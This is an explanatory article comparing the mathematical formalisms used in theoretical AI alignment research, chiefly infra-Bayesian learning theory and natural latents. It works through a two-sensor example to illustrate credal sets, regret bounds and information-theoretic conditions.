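# The different mathematical languages of theoretical AI alignment research

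## The research programs and one example to compare them on

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents in general, in the hope that they will help people build safe AI systems. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a future AI system far more capable than either. The field is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing language models, whereas people in agent foundations mostly try to prove theorems.

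*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a December 2025 survey, lists agency, optimization strength, decision theory, abstractions and concepts among the things the field tries to formalize. The plan is to work out what it means for an agent to be aligned, whatever the agent is made of, then find impossibility results and necessary conditions, and eventually design systems that stay safe when they reason about themselves.

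Researchers use mathematics partly to make questions about alignment precise enough to answer. Petillo observes in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that the imprecision that lets anyone join an informal discussion of what it means to have a goal also makes such questions intractable. Another motive is to be confident that a superintelligent system is safe before it is trained. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that the founders of Sequent, a new non-profit that brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the theory group Timaeus, doubt that the experimental programs at AI companies will give anyone this confidence.

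### A field without agreed concepts

Researchers often call agent foundations preparadigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for the concepts, theories and methods that researchers in a mature science share. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, explains that researchers in the field don't share a paradigm, but they do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems they want one for. Many of Dovetail's projects therefore aim to find a definition, whereas a researcher in an older science would start with one.

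*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the same condition from the perspective of a researcher in the field. Researchers want to understand a real phenomenon that does not depend on any particular material, but they are unsure exactly which phenomenon it is, so they are still working out "what mathematical objects are the right ones to be working with". Altair takes the theory of computation as an example to follow. Alan Turing wanted to understand computation well enough to build better computers, and Altair doubts that experiments settled any difficulty in Turing's 1936 paper.

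A long reply to the essay disputes the comparison. The critic argues that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful but forget the much larger amount that didn't. They also expect a good theory of agents to make predictions about humans and current AI models, which researchers can already study. Another commenter answers that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that relativity and information theory owed a lot to reasoning from first principles. The dispute matters for the choice of mathematics because a field that runs few experiments has few ways to rule out an unproductive formalism.

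### Five programs

A formalism is a set of basic mathematical objects, called primitives, with rules for reasoning about them. Its users do not define the primitives from anything simpler. Five research programs in or near agent foundations start from different primitives.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel pursue the learning-theoretic agenda, which extends the mathematics of machine learning. In their best-known theory, infra-Bayesianism, an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated application on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy describes a two-person team that had spent about $400,000 in the past year and wanted to hire a third researcher. The application raised no money. Much of this work first appears on the web forum LessWrong, whose *Agent Foundations* topic index lists three papers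 that Kosoy posted between April and September 2026 on "stringological" sequence prediction (stringology is the study of algorithms on strings of symbols).

John Wentworth and David Lorell use random variables and entropy to study natural latents, hidden variables that different observers could be expected to find in the same data. In September 2025, they published a paper on latents that stay stable across different observers' concepts. Sam Eisenstat is also developing condensation, a related theory of concepts, and set out new research directions for it in July 2026.

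In the causal program, Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Lewis Hammond and others use graphs to describe agents, with arrows that stand for influence. One recent paper is *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, which the Cooperative AI Foundation lists under CLeaR 2026, a conference on causal learning. Scott Garrabrant approaches causality through partitions, which divide a set of possible worlds into non-overlapping parts. A paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on "factored space models", listed in the December 2025 survey, continues this work.

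Garrabrant also introduced Cartesian frames, in 2020. A Cartesian frame is a table that shows which world results from each combination of an agent's option and an environment's option. Frames are naturally described in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A separate small group around Sahil K hopes to use category theory to infer an AI system's goals regardless of the hardware it runs on.

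The remaining research program measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Its central object is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every environment that a program could compute and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In July 2026 a new organization, AIXI Labs, announced that it would study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and apply the results to agents built on language models. AIXI Labs lists Cole Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar as its core team in a job advertisement. Wyeth now expects powerful AI quite soon and is moving from curiosity-driven theory towards direct safety work.

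These research programs are small. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that three full-time researchers work on the learning-theoretic agenda and between one and ten on natural abstractions, the heading under which it places Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat. It estimates that over a hundred work on safeguards, the filters and monitors that companies put around their models. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-day conference planned for about 35 people.

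### Two noisy sensors

These formalisms can be compared numerically on a small example. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit Z. Two sensors, X and Y, each report Z, and each independently misreports it 1% of the time. An agent sees only X's reading and guesses Y's. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The guess does not affect the sensors.

A *random variable* is a quantity whose value depends on how things turn out; formally, it is a function that assigns a value to every possible outcome. Z, X and Y are random variables on eight outcomes, which fall into four kinds:

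| What happens | Number of outcomes | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors are right | 2 | 0.49005 | 0.9801 |
| Only X is wrong | 2 | 0.00495 | 0.0099 |
| Only Y is wrong | 2 | 0.00495 | 0.0099 |
| Both sensors are wrong | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The sensors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability 0.9801 + 0.0001 = 0.9802. An observer who saw both read 0 could be 99.99% sure that Z is 0, but if the sensors disagreed, the odds would be back to even.

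Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) for all values. The two sensors are conditionally independent given Z. For example, when Z is 0, both sensors read 0 with probability 0.9801, which is 0.99 × 0.99. When Z is unknown, the sensors are far from independent, because both read 0 with probability 0.4901, compared with 0.25 for two independent fair bits.

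*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out X's value. Each sensor reads 0 or 1 equally often, so its reading has an entropy of 1 bit. Whether a given sensor has made a mistake is much less uncertain, with an entropy of 0.081 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. An observer who has read sensor X is uncertain about sensor Y only because the two might disagree. They disagree with probability 0.0198, which leaves 0.14 bits of entropy in Y, so the sensors share about 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits. Each sensor shares about 0.92 bits with the hidden bit.

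*Conditional mutual information*, written I(X; Y | Z), is the information that X and Y share, on average, when the observer already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, as they are here. Extra knowledge can also increase the shared information. If the observer learns only whether the two sensors agree, X then determines Y completely, and the shared information rises from 0.86 bits to 1 bit.

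A *causal graph* is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. The graph for this example has an arrow from Z to X and another from Z to Y. An arrow is a claim about what would happen if somebody intervened. If a technician forced X to read 1, Y would read 1 half the time, but an observer who saw X read 1 without any intervention should expect Y to read 1 with probability 0.9802.

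*Expected reward* is the average reward, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The agent can follow one of four fixed policies: copy X (expected reward 0.9802), guess the opposite of X (0.0198), always guess 0 (0.5), or always guess 1 (0.5).

*Regret* is how much reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. An agent that always guesses 0 has an expected regret of 0.4802 per guess, or about 480 over a thousand guesses. An agent that copies X guesses wrong about one time in fifty, but its expected regret is zero because no policy could do better with what the agent sees. The concept is most useful when the agent does not know its environment. If Y reported the opposite of Z 99% of the time, for example, copying X would earn only 0.0198 per guess. Learning theorists look for a single rule whose regret stays small in every environment of some class.

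Their guarantees often rest on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose an agent plays many rounds, learns Y after each guess, and updates by Bayes' rule. It considers only two hypotheses, that the wiring of Y is normal throughout and that it is reversed throughout, and starts by giving them equal probability. Each agreement between the sensors multiplies the odds of normal wiring by about 49.5, and each disagreement divides them by the same number, so the agent becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis within a few rounds. Now suppose the wiring is normal for a hundred rounds and a technician then reverses it, so that neither hypothesis is true. The agent has so much evidence for normal wiring that it keeps copying X for roughly another hundred rounds, and loses about 96 points by doing so.

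A wider set of hypotheses would fix this failure, but the general problem is harder because a real environment may contain other agents as complicated as the learner. Game theorists call one form of it the grain of truth problem, in which each player has to assign nonzero probability to what the others actually do. Kosoy lists avoiding that problem among the aims of infra-Bayesian work on multiple agents, and AIXI Labs is also interested in learning algorithms for environments outside the agent's hypotheses.

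### What "incompatible" can mean

People who call two formalisms incompatible may mean any of three things. The mildest is that they differ in notation. For example, "X and Y are conditionally independent given Z" and "I(X; Y | Z) = 0" are the same claim, and anyone who knows both definitions can translate between them without loss. Similarly, the 0.86 bits that the sensors share are 0.60 nats if we use natural logarithms.

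A difference of primitives is more fundamental, because a translation may exist in full, in one direction only, or not at all. A researcher can calculate the table of probabilities above from the causal graph and the sensors' error rates, but cannot recover the graph from the table alone. A graph with arrows from X to Z and from Z to Y fits the same table. In that graph, forcing X to read 1 makes Y read 1 with probability 0.9802, whereas in the original graph the probability is 0.5. Distinguishing the two graphs requires information beyond the probabilities. Researchers therefore have to prove, for each pair of formalisms, whether a translation exists.

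Translating between formalisms cannot resolve contradictory assumptions. For example, one theory may assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, while another assumes that it is not. Textbook reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from reward, commonly assumes ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI Labs objects that this ignores catastrophic traps. Theorems based on contradictory assumptions may all be correct, but researchers who apply them to the same AI system are in conflict, because at most one set of assumptions can be true of that system. Researchers can agree or disagree about assumptions like these whether or not they use the same formalism.

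It is an open question whether differences of notation, primitives or assumptions have blocked shared progress. Complaints about the field's divisions are easy to find. *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, Moonshot Alignment Program's guide for newcomers, calls the field "highly fragmented across different researchers" and asks readers to piece the scattered work together. In the discussion under the July announcement, a member of AIXI Labs hopes to develop a "common language" with other safety researchers and academic learning theorists. But small teams may be scattered simply because they work on different problems, in which case a shared notation would change little. To show that the mathematics itself is an obstacle, one would want to find a team that needed a result but could not use it because of the mathematical language it was in, or an error that survived because too few people could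 read the proof.

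## The case for sets of probabilities and learning theory

An AI system that acts in the physical world is a small part of that world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent. The agent also has to predict its own hardware. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy explained that an agent must be able to calculate with all of its hypotheses, so each one must be simpler than the agent, which is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Realizability therefore fails, and theorems that assume it guarantee nothing about such an agent.

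Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses a coin to show how Bayesian reasoning can go wrong. An agent assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias initially equally likely. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the agent settles on a probability of 1/2, which is the best approximation among its hypotheses. But if the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), more data doesn't help, because at the end of each run the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, and that side then fails to appear for the whole of the next run.

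A commenter under Gelb's essay doubts that an agent must be able to compute a hypothesis to learn that it is true. For example, suppose an unknown function labels each network with the size of either its largest clique (a group of nodes all connected to one another) or its largest independent set (a group of nodes with no connections between them). No efficient method is known for computing either, but the agent can find out which function it faces by asking for the label of a single fully connected network. Kosoy concedes the point but considers such cases contrived. Kosoy thinks it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

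### Credal sets and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. The agent can represent this by the set of all probability distributions that make the even-numbered bits 0 with certainty. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why the agent could not average over the set. Kosoy replied that the average would be a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too. The agent can only use distributions that it can compute, so by averaging it would assume, without grounds, that the sequence of odd-numbered bits is fairly simple.

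A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. It represents what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify one particular probability. The *lower expectation* of a reward f is its expected value under the least favourable distribution in the credal set C:

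E_C[f] = min over p in C of E_p[f]

*Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) explains that the lower expectations of all possible rewards together determine the credal set. A researcher can therefore describe the same belief as a credal set or as lower expectations.

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), illustrates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically value a bet that pays $100 on red less if the ball is drawn from the second urn, and likewise for black. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the two bets on the second urn would have to add up to $100, so they couldn't both be below $50. If the person instead believes that the probability of red lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on the second urn has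 a lower expectation (the smallest expected value over that range) of $40, compared with $50 for the first.

The decision rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation. It is called *maximin* for rewards and *minimax* for losses. The rule has the same mathematical form as a game against an opponent who picks the distribution, but Kosoy does not assume that the world is hostile. The opponent only represents caution about uncertainty that the agent can't quantify. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should be this cautious. Making the set convex doesn't change which option the rule chooses, because adding mixtures of distributions never lowers the lowest expectation.

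In the two-sensor example, suppose the agent knows only that Y's error rate e is between 0 and 20%, while X still misreports 1% of the time. Each value of e gives one distribution over the hidden bit and the two readings, and these distributions form a line segment, which is a credal set. An agent that copies X is right when the sensors agree, so its expected reward is 0.99(1 − e) + 0.01e = 0.99 − 0.98e. The worst case is e = 0.2, which gives 0.794. The table shows the guaranteed reward for each fixed policy as the agent's knowledge of e gets weaker.

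| Policy | e is 1% | e is between 0 and 20% | e could be anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X | 0.9802 | 0.794 | 0.01 |
| Guess the opposite of X | 0.0198 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always guess 0, or always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The maximin agent copies X in the first two cases and ignores it in the third. A Bayesian agent that considers all error rates from 0 to 20% equally likely would also copy X and expect to earn 0.892. That figure depends on the choice of prior, whereas 0.794 is guaranteed for every error rate in the range.

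Gelb describes a bet that a Bayesian accepts and an infra-Bayesian declines. There are two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and a powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may decline. Bob, the Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to whether he is right, so he values the bet at 5 cents. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong, so his actual expected loss is 47.5 cents. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that leaves open how Omega chooses. Every bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she declines. Bob could also avoid the loss if he considered the hypothesis that Omega's choice depends on his answers, but Gelb considers this an odd causal structure to have to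 postulate.

### How to update without abandoning the plan

Agents also have to revise their beliefs as they make observations. An agent that uses the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the credal set, can end up abandoning a plan it was right to make.

Suppose Y's error rate could be anything, as in the last column of the table, and the agent may also decline to guess and collect a sure 0.4. Before it looks at X, its best plan is to guess 0 whatever X reads, which guarantees 0.5. Suppose X then reads 0. If the agent updates each distribution separately, the probability that Y is 0 ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, so guessing either 0 or 1 is worth only 0.01 in the worst case. The agent therefore declines, and it would also decline if X read 1. Either way it gets 0.4, although its original plan guaranteed 0.5.

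The plan was good because it hedged between the two values of X. If an agent always guesses 0, a high error rate in Y hurts it when X reads 0 but helps it when X reads 1, and the two effects cancel. After the naive update, the agent ignores the case that didn't happen. Kosoy gave the same explanation on AXRP, and noted that an agent with a credal set can avoid the problem by choosing its whole policy in advance and sticking to it. An agent that updates as it goes needs a richer mathematical object than a credal set.

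Infra-Bayesianism uses *a-measures* (affine measures). An a-measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and a constant b, and it assigns to a reward f the value λ·E_μ[f] + b. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to update an a-measure in problems with finitely many outcomes. When the agent observes an event, it keeps only the part of λμ that is consistent with the event, so the new scale factor reflects how likely the event was. It then adds to b the expected reward that its plan would have earned in the cases now ruled out.

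In the sensor example, each error rate e starts with λ = 1 and b = 0. X reads 0 half the time, so once the agent sees this reading, the scale factor becomes 0.5. If X had read 1, the plan of guessing 0 would have succeeded with probability 0.01 + 0.98e, so the constant becomes 0.005 + 0.49e. The agent now compares its options:

- Guessing 0 is worth 0.5(0.99 − 0.98e) + 0.005 + 0.49e, which is 0.5 for every e.
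- Declining is worth 0.5(0.4) + 0.005 + 0.49e, which is 0.205 in the worst case.
- Guessing 1 is worth 0.01 + 0.98e, which is 0.01 in the worst case.

The agent guesses 0, as it planned. A final rescaling assigns the value 1 to a constant reward of 1 and the value 0 to a constant reward of 0, without changing the order of the options. If the set contains only one distribution, the constant is the same for every option, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

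Much of this has precedents in economics. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the maximin rule in 1989, and in 1993 they described an update rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one. Under their rule, a person who has observed an event compares complete plans that differ only in what they prescribe after that event. In the thesis, Kosoy cites the classical work on the "non-unique prior", another name for a credal set. Kosoy told AXRP that imprecise probability was already known in decision theory and mathematical economics, and that the main novelty was connecting it to reinforcement learning. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) stresses that no single operation should be called the update of an imprecise model, since different rules preserve coherence under different conditions. The argument for the infra-Bayesian rule is that an agent that follows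 it keeps to its plans.

### What counts as learning

An agent can treat each hypothesis about the world as a credal set, give each hypothesis an ordinary prior probability, and assume the worst within each set. Kosoy told AXRP that if the real world falls inside one of these sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. This approach still requires at least one hypothesis to be true, but it weakens the realizability assumption because a vague hypothesis is much easier to get right than an exact one.

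Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, which has to be redefined for credal sets. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent's expected reward with the best reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. They call a class of hypotheses *learnable* if some algorithm keeps its regret over N rounds below a constant times N^p, for some p less than 1, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. Regret per round then goes to zero. If regret grows like √N, for example, regret per round falls a hundredfold between round 100 and round one million.

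The earlier agent has only two hypotheses, that Y's wiring is normal throughout and that it is reversed throughout. A malicious technician who tracked the agent's odds could set the wiring against its next guess every time. If the agent copies X whenever the odds are even, it would then earn just 0.0198 per round. Suppose the agent also has a third hypothesis, that Y's error rate could be anything in any round. This hypothesis is true whatever the technician does, and it guarantees 0.5 per round to an agent that ignores X. Appel and Kosoy show that low regret on every hypothesis lets an agent match the best guarantee offered by any true one. A learner with small regret on all three hypotheses would therefore average at least about 0.5 in the long run, and about 0.98 if the wiring stayed normal.

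Some classes are not learnable because of *traps*, mistakes that the agent can't undo. Suppose that in one environment an opening guess of 0 switches off all later rewards, and in another an opening guess of 1 does. The agent can't tell them apart before it guesses, so in at least one of them it has at least a 50% chance of losing all later rewards. Its regret there is at least about 0.49N, so regret per round never goes to zero. The theorems of 2024 and 2025 concern settings without traps. In those settings, an agent's choice may influence how the environment behaves later, but only within the same credal sets, and the standard of comparison is already based on the worst behaviour those sets allow.

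### The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025

Kosoy studies a version of the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and sees an outcome. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and the outcome in each round may come from any distribution in that set. The choice of distribution can depend in any way on earlier rounds.

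One example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and depends partly on the timing of the lights. Standard bandit theory doesn't apply, because the split has no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit theory, which allows rewards to change arbitrarily between rounds, doesn't apply either, because there are infinitely many timings and a small change in timing might cause a sudden change in traffic. The city can still learn the timing that works best under the worst split.

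Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. It keeps all hypotheses that fit the data, selects the one that guarantees the highest reward, and pulls that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome substantially narrows the field. The agent either earns what the hypothesis guarantees or finds evidence against it. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

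(R / sine) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The number of rounds |
| D_Z | The dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly how many unknown numbers the agent has to learn |
| D_W | The number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome |
| R | A generalized condition number, which measures how much the problem can magnify small errors |
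| sine | The angle at which the set of outcomes allowed by a hypothesis meets the edge of the set of all possible outcomes; 1 is best, and values near 0 mean that it barely grazes the edge |
| C | The difference between the highest and lowest possible reward |

The bound does not depend on the number of arms, which can be infinite. Regret grows only with the logarithm of N if there is a gap between hypotheses. A gap means that whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis recommends an inferior arm, the outcomes of pulling that arm clearly contradict the hypothesis. Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that any bound of this kind must depend in some way on D_Z, R and the sine. It is unknown whether such a bound must also depend on D_W.

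The theorem requires each hypothesis to fix certain averages or probabilities exactly and leave everything else open. "Y's error rate is at most 20%" is an inequality, so the theorem does not directly cover it. Kosoy found that simple problems with inequalities often have poor regret bounds, and proved that for one natural family of them, no single exponent below 1 works in the regret bound for every dimension.

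Appel and Kosoy allow any closed convex set of probability distributions. They have in mind agents such as a household robot, which can predict its own movements with a single distribution but needs a set of them to describe people's behaviour. Their analysis uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent must give up while it still can't tell the hypotheses apart. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's estimates improve, and the agent can make good enough estimates, the class of hypotheses is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of the estimation error, no algorithm can learn the class.

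The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds were persistently inaccurate, the bettor for a true hypothesis would keep making money until it had more than all the wealth in the market. That is impossible, so the odds have to become accurate. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the reward, which keeps the estimates from being too high.

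They apply the theory to two problems and improve on the best earlier bounds for both, again up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits of the 2024 kind, with finitely many outcomes | (1/sine + 1) · R · D_Z² · √(D_W · N) | (1/sine + 1) · R · D_Z · √(D_W · N) |
| Reinforcement learning in episodes | H² · (S · A · N²)^(1/3) | H · √(S³ · A · N) |

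In the second problem, the agent moves between S states by choosing among A actions, for N episodes of H steps each, and a credal set governs each move. The new regret bound improves on the old one in its dependence on N but is worse in its dependence on S. If N increases a millionfold, the new bound on regret per episode falls by a factor of 1,000 and the old one by a factor of 100. One factor of H in the difference between the bounds comes from an assumption about reward size that the earlier work did not make.

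Neither work shows that an agent could run these algorithms in a reasonable time. The 2024 analysis leaves out how much computation the algorithms need. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for episodes is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match it. This gap is significant because the theory starts from the limited computing power of agents.

### Is the mathematics heavier than the problem needs?

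The original presentation of infra-Bayesianism, a theory about incomplete hypotheses, is demanding because it uses signed measures and convex cones in infinite-dimensional spaces. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that much of this is a technicality and that the basic intuition needs only convex sets of distributions.

To keep the mathematics simple, Gelb's introductory sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, leaves most of it out and uses only credal sets to develop hypotheses, the minimax rule, regret and learnability. More general objects appear only in the fifth part, which deals with problems like Newcomb's, where a predictor acts on a forecast of the agent's choice. The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 also use only credal sets. The more general objects are useful when an agent must update partway through a plan, as in the sensor example above, but someone who only wants to know what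 an agent can learn does not need them.

Credal sets, the main primitive of infra-Bayesianism, are also familiar outside alignment research. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses them for machine learning models whose data in deployment differ from their training data. It infers a credal set from several training sets and derives error bounds for finite hypothesis classes, with and without realizability.

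A-measures are manageable in small problems too. The 2026 paper by Aryal and colleagues, which a workshop accepted, describes what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Their program stores only the corner points of each set of a-measures, since the update never creates new corners. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also occasionally costs 1,000. (The paper calls this arm a trap, but the loss is a large one-off cost and not an irreversible change.)

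When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did equally well, but one that believed only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equal to the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior had a median regret of 0.4 in that case. The program handles only small problems in which the environment has no changing state. Aryal and colleagues also report that their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so they have not shown that the agent learns in Appel and Kosoy's sense.

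## The case for random variables and information theory

Two agents with equally low regret may describe the world in entirely different terms, which is a problem if one of them is an AI system that people need to understand. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another agent's, whatever the other agent's concepts are. The two agents might be a person and an AI system, two people from different cultures, or a scientist today and a future scientist whose theory nobody has thought of yet.

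Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have radically different internal structures, a point popularized by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In the two-sensor example, Alice's model might contain a hidden bit that causes both readings. Bob's might instead treat X as a fair coin flip that Y repeats with probability 0.9802, with no hidden bit. Both models give the same probability to every pair of readings, so Alice and Bob would never disagree about what the sensors are likely to show.

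In practice, concepts often do match. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it. Neural networks also seem to contain representations of many human concepts, and engineers have successfully merged different networks. But researchers still lack a theorem that guarantees a match under stated conditions.

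In this theory, a concept is a *latent variable*, a variable in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe but that helps to explain what it does observe. The uncertainty about Alice's latent variable that remains after learning the value of Bob's is a conditional entropy. If it is zero, Bob's model contains Alice's concept. Entropy also doesn't depend on labels, which makes it useful for comparing minds that have no common vocabulary. If Alice's latent variable takes the values "hot" and "cold" and Bob's takes the values 1 and 0, the entropy of one given the other is zero as long as the values correspond.

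Wentworth described a broader aim in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). He wants a method for recovering a system's model of the world from its low-level workings, whether the system is a bacterium, a market or a neural network. Biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it modelled its surroundings and pursued sugar, but their equations describe only chemical dynamics, not goals or a world model.

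### Mediation and redundancy

A *natural latent* is a latent variable Λ that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. *Mediation* means that the observables X and Y are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. *Redundancy* means that either observable alone is enough to work out Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container at equilibrium. Let X and Y be the exact states of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. A physicist could estimate the temperature very precisely from either X or Y, which is redundancy. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once the physicist knows the temperature, X gives almost no further information about Y, which is mediation.

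Most other variables fail one of the conditions. The exact state of the first region satisfies mediation, since someone who knows X can learn nothing more about X from Y, but nobody could work it out from the second region. Whether the gas is warmer than 20°C satisfies redundancy, but it fails mediation because it leaves out most of what the regions have in common. Temperature is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable.

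Both conditions usually hold only approximately, so each has an error measured in bits. The mediation error is I(X; Y | Λ), the information that X and Y still share once Λ is known. There are two ways to measure redundancy errors:

- In the *stochastic* definition, the errors are I(Λ; X | Y) and I(Λ; Y | X). They are small if someone who has seen one observable would learn little more about Λ from the other.
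- In the *deterministic* definition, the errors are H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y). They are small if someone who has seen either observable is nearly certain of Λ.

The deterministic definition is stricter, because I(Λ; X | Y) can never exceed H(Λ | Y). A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") illustrated the difference with a bathroom. At some temperatures the mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, and vice versa, but you still don't know the temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another reader noticed that the example works only if goose pimples appear at roughly the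 same temperatures as the fog.

Wentworth and Lorell began with the stochastic definition. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they call their earlier paper "mediocre" because its guarantees about translation came with a confusing caveat. Suppose Alice combines the temperature of the gas with an unrelated coin flip. The combination is still a stochastic natural latent, because neither region of gas contains information about the coin. But Bob has no reason to include the coin flip in his model, so Alice's concept will not translate into it. The deterministic definition rules out this case, because the coin adds a full bit to each redundancy error.

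*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* adds that the stricter definition makes the proofs much shorter and the error bounds better. Little generality is lost, because if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. The first proof of this contained an invalid step, and a new one took another year. The stochastic definition is still useful for searching data, because a researcher only has to look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

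### How natural is the hidden bit?

The table compares three candidate latents for the two sensors. Each redundancy figure is the sum of the errors for X and Y, in bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error (stochastic) | Redundancy error (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden bit Z | 0 | 0.119 | 0.162 |
| The reading of X | 0 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| A constant | 0.860 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden bit Z has no mediation error because the sensors X and Y make their mistakes independently. Its stochastic redundancy error is about 0.060 bits for each sensor. Someone who has read Y still has 0.140 bits of uncertainty about X, and learning Z would reduce this to 0.081 bits, so X and Z share about 0.060 bits that cannot be learned from Y. The reading of X is also a perfect mediator, but Y determines it less well than it determines Z. A constant can be worked out from either sensor, but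 it explains none of the 0.860 bits that they share.

By the stochastic definition, the hidden bit has the lowest total error. By the deterministic definition, the reading of X has a slightly lower total, although its largest single error is 0.140 bits, compared with 0.081 for Z. No variable is an exact natural latent here. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some quantity that can be calculated from either observable alone makes the two independent. Because all four combinations of sensor readings are possible, any such quantity would have to be constant, and a constant can't make correlated readings independent.

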